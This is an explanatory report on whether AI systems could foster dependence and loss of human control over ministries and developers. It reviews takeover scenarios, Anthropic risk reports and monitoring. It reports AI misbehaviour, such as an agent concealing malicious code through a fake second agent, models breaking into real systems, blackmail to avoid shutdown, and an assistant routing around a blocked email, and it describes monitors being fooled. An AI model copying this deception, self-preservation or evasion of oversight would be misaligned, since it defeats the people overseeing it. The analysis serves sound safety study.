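# Could an AI System Manipulate Its Developers and Governments into Dependence?

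## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Within a few years, offices, ministries and AI companies themselves have begun using AI systems to write, advise and program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, estimates that at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week. Some people conclude from this spread that AI systems are manipulating developers and governments into a dependence that nobody will be able to undo.

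The strongest form of the claim is that dependence grows in a loop. An AI system advises the people who build it and the officials who regulate or use it, and its advice changes what they believe and choose. Their choices give the system more work and access, the staff who used to do that work leave, and the old procedures lapse. Each round makes the next one easier, until going back is no longer feasible and the people nominally in charge carry out decisions that the system has shaped. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which surveys definitions in the field, includes Anthony Aguirre's term for that end state, "control inversion", in which an AI comes to control its controllers.

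A popular version of the claim ends with people becoming cyborgs, joined to machines by implants or by constant close reliance. It has no canonical author, and writers disagree about what would cause this future. American Thinker's *Are We Sleepwalking Toward a Transhuman Future?* (2025), an opinion piece, asks whether unchecked technological progress, which has no aims, is "quietly guiding humanity" there. Steve Watson, who studies AI in education, expects a "cyborg-like" future because people and AI applications keep adapting to each other, according to the University of Cambridge's summary of his paper. In *Cyborg Takeover*, a forum post they label "paranoid speculation", Soundar and alkjash (2026) worry instead that people working in close union with AI will become dangerous before any AI does so alone. The Nation (2026) reports that some technology leaders speak of merging with AI as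 something to look forward to.

### What the systems are and how companies train them

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a vast amount of existing text. It contains a neural network, which is made of layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections, called "weights", determine the model's output. In the first stage of training, the network makes predictions on billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This produces a base model, which has broad abilities but is hard to control. Developers then refine it, largely by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

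The score can come from people who rate the model's answers, in which case training shifts the weights toward the kind of answer they prefer. It can also come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests or a sum comes out right. Both methods strengthen whatever earned the score rather than writing an explicit goal into the model, so the result may differ from what the developers intended. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became better at convincing the people who judged them, but no more likely to be right. Such a mismatch between what a system does and what its developers intended is called misalignment, and it is why an AI could, in principle, push people toward something that no person chose.

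An agent is a model with tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. It plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and continues, with little or no human supervision. A chatbot can change the world only through the people who read its output, but an agent can also send emails and rewrite files itself, so people can hand over far more work to it.

### Three readings of one story

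Suppose a ministry with a briefing unit of twenty people buys an AI tool that reads the incoming papers and gives the minister a two-page summary each morning, with the options ranked. The summaries are good. Three years later, the unit has four people, the minister chooses the top option nine times in ten, other departments write their papers to suit the tool, and the ministry renews the contract without inviting rival bids.

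The AI may be steering, meaning that it acts to bring this outcome about. Training might have left it with a tendency to favour whatever keeps it in use, so that it omits its past errors from its summaries and gives a low ranking to any option that would bring staff back.

Perhaps the dependence comes only from drift, in which many separate choices lead to an outcome nobody was aiming at. For example, a manager at a ministry might leave a vacancy open because an AI tool saves time, and later managers might do the same, until the ministry can no longer brief its minister without the tool.

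Alternatively, people may be doing the manipulating, with AI as their tool. The vendor may have tuned the rankings to favour policies that require more of its software, or a senior official may have written instructions that send unwelcome options to the bottom of the page. The Scientific American opinion piece *AI Doesn’t Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do* makes this case about consumer technology. It argues that companies use AI to build each user a flattering, personalised world and so guide people toward "constrained ideas and outcomes", because that is good for business.

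In every case, an outsider would see competent summaries, a smaller unit and a renewed contract, so the outcome alone cannot show which account is true. Better evidence would come from the vendor's instructions to the model, the dates and reasons of the staffing decisions, and tests that give the model the same papers with and without its own contract at stake. More than one account can be true, since a vendor may profit from drift without having caused it.

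Accidental dependence and deliberate manipulation need different remedies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates adversarial cases, in which an AI system intentionally seeks to undermine human control, from accidental ones, and places overdependence among the accidents. It recommends measures like circuit breakers for accidents and an escalating response to an adversary. A ministry that mistook accidental dependence for sabotage would search the model for a motive instead of filling its sixteen empty posts. If it made the opposite mistake, it might ask the system that was sabotaging it to draft the recovery plan.

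### Persuasion, manipulation, dependence and capture

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether fairly or unfairly, so it includes both sound arguments and lies. The ranked list is a harder case because it contains no argument, yet the minister would choose differently if the order changed. It counts as persuasion here because the order is part of what the tool communicates.

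In this report, manipulation means influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment, whether or not anyone or anything aimed at that effect. For example, a chatbot might praise a weak plan because raters rewarded agreeable answers during training, a tendency known as sycophancy. The praise bypasses the user's judgment, so it counts as manipulation here, though possibly nothing aimed at that. Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as changing beliefs or behaviour "to achieve some goal", which would leave this case in doubt. Who or what, if anything, aimed at the effect is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

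Dependence is reliance that has become too costly or too difficult to give up. Most people can no longer light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but this hardly matters while shops sell matches. The payments company Klarna came closer to dependence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Klarna reported an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, and that it sharply slowed its hiring. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and did well on routine queries. Service on unusual cases then deteriorated, the chief executive conceded that the cuts had gone too far, and the company began to rehire. Klarna had relied heavily on the assistant, and reversing that was expensive and embarrassing, but it was still able to do so, so its reliance fell short of dependence.

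Institutional capture is a state in which an organisation's decisions serve the interests of something it is meant to direct or oversee. Suppose the ministry asks the tool to draft the criteria for renewing the tool's own contract, and the criteria turn out to be sensible. The procedure is bad, but capture begins only if the decisions come to favour the tool or its vendor over the public. Saying that software has interests does not require a theory of machine minds. Chin and colleagues treat an AI as having goals when its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, and leave aside whether it is conscious.

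### Active and passive loss of control

Researchers use the term "loss of control" for the worst outcomes, but *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the existing definitions and found no consensus firm enough for policymakers to use. Bengio and colleagues define it as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. They distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI system acts to undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely so heavily on AI for decisions or other important functions that their control decays. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also includes both forms.

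According to the earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the passive form could arise because the systems' decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or because people trust the systems so strongly that they stop checking and no rule requires them to continue. The report also divides active cases by whether someone designed or instructed the AI to undermine control. The ministry's three possible histories fit this scheme fairly well. Steering by a misaligned model would be active and unintended by any person, drift would be passive, and an official's hidden instructions could produce an intended active case. The scheme fits less well if a vendor biases the rankings, because the vendor may keep full control of the AI while the minister loses control of policy.

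According to Bengio and colleagues, active loss of control requires that a system have sufficient capabilities, have a propensity to use them harmfully, and be deployed in a way that gives it the access and opportunity to do so. They list seven relevant capabilities, defined only by observable outputs and effects. The right-hand column below applies each one to the imaginary ministry.

| Capability | What it means | In the ministry |
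|---|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Making and carrying out plans, using tools, pursuing long-term goals despite obstacles | Pursuing one aim across hundreds of briefings |
| Deception | Systematically producing false beliefs in others | Leaving the minister with a false picture of the tool's error rate |
| Theory of mind | Inferring and predicting people's beliefs, motives and reasoning | Predicting which wording this minister will accept |
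| Situational awareness | Using information about itself and its context | Recognising an audit and behaving differently during it |
| Oversight evasion | Getting round or disabling monitoring | Keeping telling details out of the logs |
| Persuasion | Convincing others to act or believe in certain ways | Moving the minister to the preferred option |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself | Surviving a cancelled contract on another server |

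An adviser that works through persuasion would rely on some of these much more than on others. It would have little need to copy itself, for example, while its users are paying to keep it running.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of these capabilities, but at levels too low to enable loss of control. Part of their reasoning is now out of date. They wrote that agents reliably failed at longer tasks, and that coding agents could reliably complete some jobs that would take a programmer about half an hour. As of December 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

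*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight properties that an AI would need for active loss of control. Three raters independently judged whether each study measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. The paper grades both persuasion and strategic deception as "weakly plausible". This grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not estimate probability. A weak grade here mostly reflects artificial test settings. No study scored high on whether its results would carry over to real use, and the systems tested date from mid-2025 or earlier. The paper also leaves out passive loss of control, so its grades are not evidence about whether the ministry drifted.

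### Losing control when no machine gains it

All these definitions focus on the AI and whether people can still constrain it. In a preprint dated July 2026, Chin and colleagues object that even authors who discuss loss of control at length seldom establish what control is. They define it by what people can do, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be certain to happen anyway, so a person who aims for the sun to rise does not control the sunrise.

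On their account, a person or institution needs four things to be in control. It must be able to set and change its goals. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. It needs enough capacity, which they call "requisite variety", to cope with whatever happens around it. The goals of its parts must also agree well enough with the goals of the whole.

The ministry could fail in all three ways without any AI taking charge. If the summaries leave out what pensioners write to it, the ministry senses badly. If the tool goes down during a flood and four people cannot do the work of twenty, the ministry lacks capacity. If the rankings reward cheap policies when the government promised fair ones, part of the ministry is working against the goals of the whole. Chin and colleagues also describe an organisation that has bought an expensive AI system and hesitates to change its goals because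 replacing the system would cost too much. A minister who drops a policy because the tool cannot handle it similarly loses some control without the tool gaining any.

They argue that humans can therefore lose control without AI gaining it. One of their examples is a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, where the judges can no longer do their job even though no machine has acquired authority over them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that whole societies could lose influence over their own institutions "without any coordinated power-seeking".

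Chin and colleagues also insist on asking who is in control, and at what level. A government that uses AI to restrict what citizens can say strengthens its own control by reducing theirs, but humanity as a whole has neither kept nor lost control. Several parties can also lose control at the same time. According to figures they cite, three companies accounted for 88 percent of businesses' paid access to language models through programming interfaces in late 2025, so a single fault could disable many organisations at once.

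This definition is broad enough to include people who miss trains and governments that lose elections, as Chin and colleagues accept, but the claim about AI is meant to be about something much worse. It therefore also requires irreversibility. Bengio and colleagues build that into their definition through how hard it is to regain control, and Chin and colleagues argue that the important question about any failure is whether one can recover from it. As a rough test, the ministry's officials could switch the tool off on a Monday and see whether they can brief the minister by Friday. If they manage it with difficulty, they have been relying on the tool heavily but can still stop. If they cannot, and could not rebuild the unit at any price the government would pay, the ministry is dependent, and it still has to find out whether the model, the vendor or its own unfilled vacancies made it so.

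## How written scenarios lead from advice to control

Writers have been telling stories like the ministry's since 1863, some as fiction and some as arguments. None is evidence that anything like this is happening. But a story that goes from a helpful machine to powerless people has to describe the steps in between, so a reader can see which steps require a machine with its own aims.

### Butler, Turing and Asimov

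In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter called "Darwin Among the Machines" by Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in the province, who signed it "Cellarius". In the letter, which appears in his *Canterbury Pieces*, Butler proposes that machines evolve through their usefulness to people, as animals evolve through natural selection. People keep and improve the machines that serve them, so the machines get better, and more and more people spend their lives tending them. Butler wrote that people were becoming "more subservient" to machines "day by day".

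In the letter, people bring about their own demotion without any plotting by machines. Butler expects it to be comfortable, like the life of a well-kept horse, because machines will still need people to feed and repair them. The letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, and Butler adds that if readers think this impossible, their servitude has already begun. But a society that cannot give up its machines has only shown that it depends on them, and people may still be giving the orders. In 1863, for example, nobody could have abolished the plough without causing a famine, even though ploughs made no decisions.

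Butler argued the other side in a second piece in the same newspaper in 1865. He called it a mistake to treat machines as rivals and described them as extra limbs, with the umbrella as an organ for keeping dry. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) returns to the darker view. In its imaginary country, a scholar persuades people that machines will one day replace them. The people can still give up their machines, but only just, because destroying every invention of the previous 271 years involves a civil war.

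The mathematician Alan Turing borrowed Butler's ending for *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk on a BBC radio discussion programme. He reasoned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage one should expect them "to take control", as in *Erewhon*. In this version, machines grow cleverer than everyone else, but people hand nothing over and there is no point of no return. *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly article on how to read Turing's remarks, observes that the passage is aimed at intellectuals who fear for their jobs, so it would be rash to treat it as a worked-out forecast.

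Isaac Asimov had published a much fuller version the year before, in the short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). In the story, people rely on giant calculating Machines to run the world economy. Then small failures appear. A steel company produces too much, a Mexican canal falls two months behind and a Spanish mercury mine falters. Stephen Byerley, the world's chief official, finds that people connected with these failures belong to a society that opposes the Machines. He concludes that they have been ignoring the Machines' instructions, and he plans to outlaw the society.

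The robot expert Susan Calvin tells Byerley that disobedience cannot work, because a Machine treats each refusal as data and adjusts its next answer so that the expected disobedience produces the right result. She says the Machines are causing the failures themselves, to move their opponents gently out of positions of influence. Their built-in law forbids them to let humanity come to harm, and they have concluded that losing the Machines would do the most harm. They will not explain this because the explanation would upset people.

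Asimov's Machines do have an aim, and it is kind. Their control becomes irreversible when they account for resistance in their calculations. Calvin admits she is guessing, though, and her guess is hard to check. A few of the Machines' opponents have done badly in business, but one would also expect that if they had ignored good advice, as Byerley first thought. The ministry's officials would face the same difficulty.

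### Christiano's two failures

Modern versions replace the all-knowing Machine with imperfectly trained AI systems. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings, described two such scenarios in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019).

One scenario, by Christiano, begins with the difficulty of measuring some goals. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and keep whichever works. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote, because nobody can quickly measure success. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, since it searches through enormous numbers of strategies for whatever raises a score. In his scenario, police forces would lower the number of complaints, eventually by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Investors would try to use their profits to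 change the world and end up surrounded by "advisors who manipulate them into thinking they've had an impact".

In this scenario, companies and agencies delegate their reasoning to AI systems that pursue a measurable target, and manipulation turns out to raise the score. No one has to want power for this to happen. For a while people notice and choose better targets. Later this work becomes too complicated for them, so they automate it too, and the automated version has the same fault. Christiano doubts there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because many people really would be getting richer.

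In the other failure, the systems do have an aim. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence would perform well in order to get deployed. Developers therefore could not tell it from an honest system by its score. Early on, such systems would look harmless and be helpful. They might "make apparently-reasonable policy recommendations in order to be more widely consulted for advice", which is almost exactly the steering account of the ministry. Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce such systems.

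In Christiano's scenario, the point of no return comes when society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Until then, an influence-seeking system gains more by behaving well, but afterwards it gains more from whatever power it would hold once such a collapse was over. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could set off the collapse. Christiano also describes a quiet version in which military leaders give an order and nothing happens, and their attempt to respond runs into the same problem.

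In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people could not simply reverse such a handover. If they had delegated the world's work to 100 billion AI "employees", they would have no other way of getting it done, and the AIs could stop anyone who tried to dismiss them. Almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would be an AI that did not want the change undone.

Christiano took a far more urgent tone in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks given in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening claim of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. Christiano puts the odds at about 50% if development continues as fast as possible. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel,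 2026), a podcast interview from the same month, Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Both figures are one expert's judgement rather than the output of a model that others could check, and the second doesn't estimate whether AI would actually overthrow the government.

Slow reliance matters less in the lectures than it did in 2019. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that Christiano described an AI that resists shutdown by recruiting human allies and setting people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to reassert control, ordinary people might not know whether the trouble came from the AI, from officials abusing it or from technology companies. An AI that can divide people in this way can resist shutdown without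 everyone depending on it, provided they disagree for long enough.

Christiano offered one real case in support. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute was testing an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude when the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. A human maintainer stood in the way, so the agent hid what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user of the product and vouched for the request. The case is evidence that agents can deceive people to finish a task. It provides little evidence about dependence, because the maintainer had never relied on the agent.

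### When the adviser belongs to someone else

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, puts the adviser inside the government. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. Its safety team finds signs that the latest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival only months behind. In the "race" ending, one of the scenario's two, the committee keeps using it.

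Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. Agent-5 advises the company's leaders and the government so well that they come to rely on it, including on how far to trust AI. They let it direct a vast build-up of factories and robots, citing competition with China. The American and Chinese systems later strike a bargain that looks to people like a peace deal. In 2030, when the AI no longer needs people, it kills them with biological weapons.

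People lose control years before anyone dies. Their last good chance to prevent this is the committee's vote, when its members have the evidence and can still shut the system down. After that, the officials who might have reversed the decision get their information from the system they would have to shut down. In the other ending, the committee slows down, investigates the model and regains control, so the outcome depends as much on a decision by frightened people as on the AI's scheming.

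In 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a shorter account in a post about an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) quotes the central passage. Cotra writes that as an AI company hands more work to its agents, a "rogue swarm" of them could come to control the company's operations and the development of its next systems. By then governments and militaries "may fully depend on these systems", which would let the swarm seize power by force.

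This scenario differs from *AI 2027* in its order of events. The agents capture the developer first, and the government can then become dependent through ordinary purchasing, without any AI having to persuade a minister. Officials buy a product because it works, believing that the company controls it, when the agents have already captured the company. A ministry that tested the tool and checked the vendor's contract might find nothing wrong. Control becomes irreversible once the state cannot function without systems that the swarm already runs. Steckler, who once commanded a US military company, doubts that armed forces would ever hand over that much control.

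### Gradual disempowerment, claim by claim

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar end without any disloyal AI. Their argument consists of six claims.

They begin by claiming that the economy, culture and the state mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that two forces keep things that way. The first is deliberate pressure, which people apply when they vote, strike, boycott or choose what to buy. The second is that institutions need people. A state needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which has given it reasons to educate them and extend their rights. Even a totalitarian state has to find people to staff its security services. Kulveit and colleagues think this need has more influence than anyone notices, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

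The third claim is that both forces weaken once AI does the work. People can't exert pressure by striking if nobody employs them. For over a century, about 60 percent of US national income has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, people would lose much of their influence over what the economy produces.

Fourth, institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, such as addictive media, and AI systems could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. A system could do this just by being good at its assigned job, without having a hidden aim.

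The fifth claim is that trouble in one area spreads to the others. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money lobbying for friendlier laws, which then make it richer.

If all this happens together, they conclude, people end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In the milder version, people stay wealthy, perhaps through dividends or a basic income, while the economy increasingly serves purposes unrelated to them. In the severe version, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

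In this scenario, ordinary managers, customers and officials hand over work to AI, then decisions, and eventually much of their culture and companionship. The point of no return has no clear date. People pass it when reversing course would take more economic and political power than they still have. They may also approach it earlier than the technology requires, because people are reluctant to spend years learning a job they expect AI to take soon. For example, a young civil servant who expects the ministry's AI briefing tool to improve has little reason to train as a briefing officer, so the ministry could run short of trained officers before the tool can replace them.

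A critic can object that many people would have both a reason and the means to stop a harmful drift toward AI control. Shareholders own the AI systems and want the profits for themselves. Voters can elect governments that tax, regulate or ban the systems. Rival firms can win customers by doing well what the machines do badly. Klarna went back to hiring people though no law required it. The drift would have to continue for years despite all of these groups, even as the harm became more obvious.

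Kulveit and colleagues reply that people might notice and still fail to coordinate, because pressure in each area weakens the defences in the others. Voters may try to use the state to protect wages, but the companies that gain from replacing workers will use their growing wealth to influence both the state and public opinion. A government that relies on taxes from AI profits has little need to please its citizens. Firms that insist on careful human oversight lose business to less careful competitors.

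This shows how correction could fail, but not that it will. The reply is most convincing about rival firms, since competition drives the process. It is weaker about voters. Pensioners do little paid work and fight in no wars, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and nobody knows how long votes would count in a country that needed no one's labour. Owners are the hardest case for them. If shareholders keep control of their machines, the result is rule by a few rich people, which is bad but not the disempowerment of humanity. For the owners to lose power as well, they would have to become something like Christiano's investors, who keep their shares but no longer know how their money is being used.

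### The shared argument in six premises

Apart from Turing's remark, which goes straight from intelligence to control, these scenarios draw on much the same sequence, which can be stated as six premises.

1. AI systems do some work so well or so cheaply that people choose them over human workers and advisers. This needs no AI with aims of its own.
2. To get more out of the systems, people give them wide access to records, money, equipment and decisions. This needs no aims either.
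3. The people who used to do the work leave, nobody trains to replace them, and the organisation comes to rely on the systems. Again, no aims are necessary.
4. The systems come to supply most of what the people in charge know, including what they know about the systems. Convenience is enough to bring this about. An AI needs aims only if it selects the information to serve its own ends, which Anthropic calls decision sabotage when the targets are decision-makers.
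5. People lose the ability to check the systems' work. Speed and complexity could cause this without any aims. A system that behaves well only when it detects a test would probably need them.
6. People lose the ability to withdraw. High costs and lost skills are enough. Active resistance to a shutdown requires a system that is pursuing something.

So drift alone could make some version of every premise true, and for the first three, that is the only version that matters. An AI would make itself useful whether it wanted influence or wanted nothing, so rising use of AI in ministries cannot show that any system is steering them. Evidence of steering would have to concern the last three premises. For example, an AI tool might write briefings that leave out its own mistakes more often than other people's.

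The six premises also lead only to dependence. For a disaster, a scenario must add that the systems do something people would reject if they understood it. In *AI 2027* this happens because the model is disloyal, and in Kulveit and colleagues' account it happens because of bad incentives that existed before the AI. Asimov leaves open whether the Machines do such a thing, since Byerley finds their rule horrible and Calvin thinks it may be wonderful.

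A long chain of premises is less likely to hold than it seems. If each of the six had an 80 percent chance of coming true, given the ones before it, the chance of all six would be about 26 percent. Steckler makes a similar point about military takeover, which would require overcoming many separate obstacles. Christiano accepts that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely", but thinks that many paths lead to the same outcome. One premise coming true can also make others more likely. If the third comes true and the experienced staff leave, for instance, it becomes harder to check the AI system's work or stop using it, so the later premises may be much more likely than 80 percent.

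The fourth premise may be the easiest to keep false. If pensioners' letters still reach the minister in full, along with complaints, audits and the views of officials who do not use the tool, the minister can find out that the tool's briefings are wrong while there is still time to hire people.

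## What could make an AI system encourage dependence

Suppose an audit finds that the ministry's briefing tool leaves out its own mistakes more often than mistakes made by people. The officials would know that the briefings favour the tool but not why, so they could not tell whether to retrain the model, change vendor or rewrite the contract. At least four causes could produce this bias, separately or together.

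A model might encourage dependence because influence would help it achieve some other goal. For example, a model that had picked up during training a long-term aim of protecting wetlands would protect more of them if ministers kept consulting it than if they switched it off. Very different goals make the same intermediate steps worthwhile, which researchers call instrumental convergence. Christiano's influence-seeking systems would work this way.

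Training that rewards approval can lead a model to encourage dependence even if the model doesn't have that goal or represent the user's future reliance at all. People tend to prefer having a job done at once to being told they could manage alone, so the process that produces sycophancy can also discourage a model from telling them they could.

The developer also wants use and revenue. Its staff may choose features, instructions and measures of success that bring people back, in which case the model carries out a human plan. That plan would depend on pricing. A company that charges by the query earns more from every extra question, while one that sells a flat monthly subscription pays for the extra computing and mainly wants customers not to cancel.

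Finally, a system could come to encourage dependence through selection, the mechanism Butler described in 1863. Developers try several versions of a model and keep the one people like, and rivals imitate it. Even if the versions differ only by accident, the ones that remain will tend to be those that people found hard to give up.

| Driver | When the model appears to believe nobody is checking | What should change the behaviour | Where to look |
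|---|---|---|---|
| A goal served by influence | More of it, especially when much is at stake | Changing what the model stands to gain | Paired tests that differ only in the stakes |
| Training on approval | Usually about the same | Changing who gives the scores, or what they like | Versions from before and after that stage of training |
| The developer's interest | About the same | New instructions or a new business model | Company documents, and advice that favours the company's own products |
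| Selection | About the same | A different rule for choosing which version to keep | Released versions compared with rejected ones |

A single conversation will rarely show whether a system is seeking approval or acting strategically. If a user dislikes flattery, a model trained on approval may learn to be brisk with that user and recommend doing the work without AI. A strategic system might give the same advice to earn trust.

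### What Anthropic's audits found

Much of the public evidence about hidden goals comes from Anthropic, which publishes long assessments of whether its own models might sabotage its work. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned autonomous actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* found "no dangerous coherent misaligned goals". Its *Alignment Risk Update* that April took the same view of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The word "coherent" is important because it limits the finding to behaviour organised around achieving something, and Anthropic readily admits that its models have other bad habits.

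The argument is much more elaborate in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic divides misalignment into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would appear across many kinds of task, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each group, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment exists by the catastrophic harm expected if it does, and then by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The sum of the results is the total risk by definition, so the difficulty is in estimating the terms, which Anthropic does largely with words like "unlikely" and "low".

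Much of this rests on the first of eight claims, that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Anthropic means the ability to deliberately undermine its oversight of the models. Current models normally work through a problem in writing before answering, and monitors can read this "chain of thought". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises the evidence in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In tests, the models were bad at reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of the chain of thought, disguising what they did and misbehaving only on selected occasions. A model like that would probably give away a secret plan, so finding no plan would be good evidence that there was none. Anthropic accepts that several of its other claims would fail if the first were false.

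Another claim is that a model would probably have to make many attempts to cause a catastrophe, so even an unreliable monitor should catch at least one. If a monitor had a one-in-ten chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, it would have about a 96 percent chance of catching at least one in thirty. But if all thirty happened in places the monitor doesn't cover, it would catch none of them.

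A model that encouraged reliance would do so mainly by talking, perhaps when giving advice. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's monitoring skips steps in which the model uses no tools, on the theory that such steps cannot be dangerous, so it would presumably miss attempts to persuade the user. Anthropic also considers eight routes to catastrophe, including weakening safety research, planting flaws in future models, escaping to outside computers and undermining decisions within major governments, but a slow growth in reliance is not among them. A model could therefore be low-risk by this standard and still encourage people to use it more than is good for them.

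Anthropic's August report gave a rating of "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It had not discovered a hidden goal. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it also retroactively changed February's rating to "low".

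In those incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the connection was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts from these tests when it published the August report.

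In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own operational security and two faults in the models, which it called motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions "in pursuit of a narrow task". The second fault is dangerous, but it is quite different from a lasting plan to gain influence. A model that breaks into a computer to complete an exercise may have no use for the computer afterward.

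### Whether anyone would notice

Mowshowitz is not convinced that Anthropic would have noticed a hidden goal if there had been one. About 141,000 test runs may have had unintended internet access, and three of them involved attacks on real systems. Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records.

A clean monitoring record offers little reassurance unless monitoring would probably have caught a hidden aim. Suppose someone initially gives a model a 10 percent chance of having such an aim. If monitoring would catch it nine times in ten, a clean record reduces that chance to about 1 percent. If monitoring would catch it only two times in ten, the chance falls only to about 8 percent.

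*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first scan had missed some transcripts, which turned out to contain a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is fairly strong evidence against other break-ins of that kind, but much weaker evidence against slanted advice, because a search for signs of internet access would not flag a briefing for leaving out an error.

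METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though they say that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

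METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a researcher acting in place of a misbehaving model disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. METR expects that current models would find this very hard because monitors would catch them planning it.

If METR is right about why the risk is low, its finding won't be reassuring for long. More capable models will be better at what today's models lack the skill to do, and a clean record will then be weaker evidence of low risk unless monitoring improves faster than the models do.

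### Tests that stage a conflict

Researchers can build a situation in which a model would gain something by pressuring or misleading people, to see whether it does. Anthropic did this in its 2025 study of agentic misalignment, in which models from several companies blackmailed a fictional user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) adds four new kinds of simulated failure. An AI auditor runs each scenario and plays the other characters, and the researchers then read the transcripts.

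One simulation comes close to the ministry's fear of an adviser that works through people. Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant to a safety team in a fictional version of Anthropic. Atlas found signs that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result and properly reported this to its superiors, who told it to drop the matter. It tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. It then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher who sympathized but feared losing her job.

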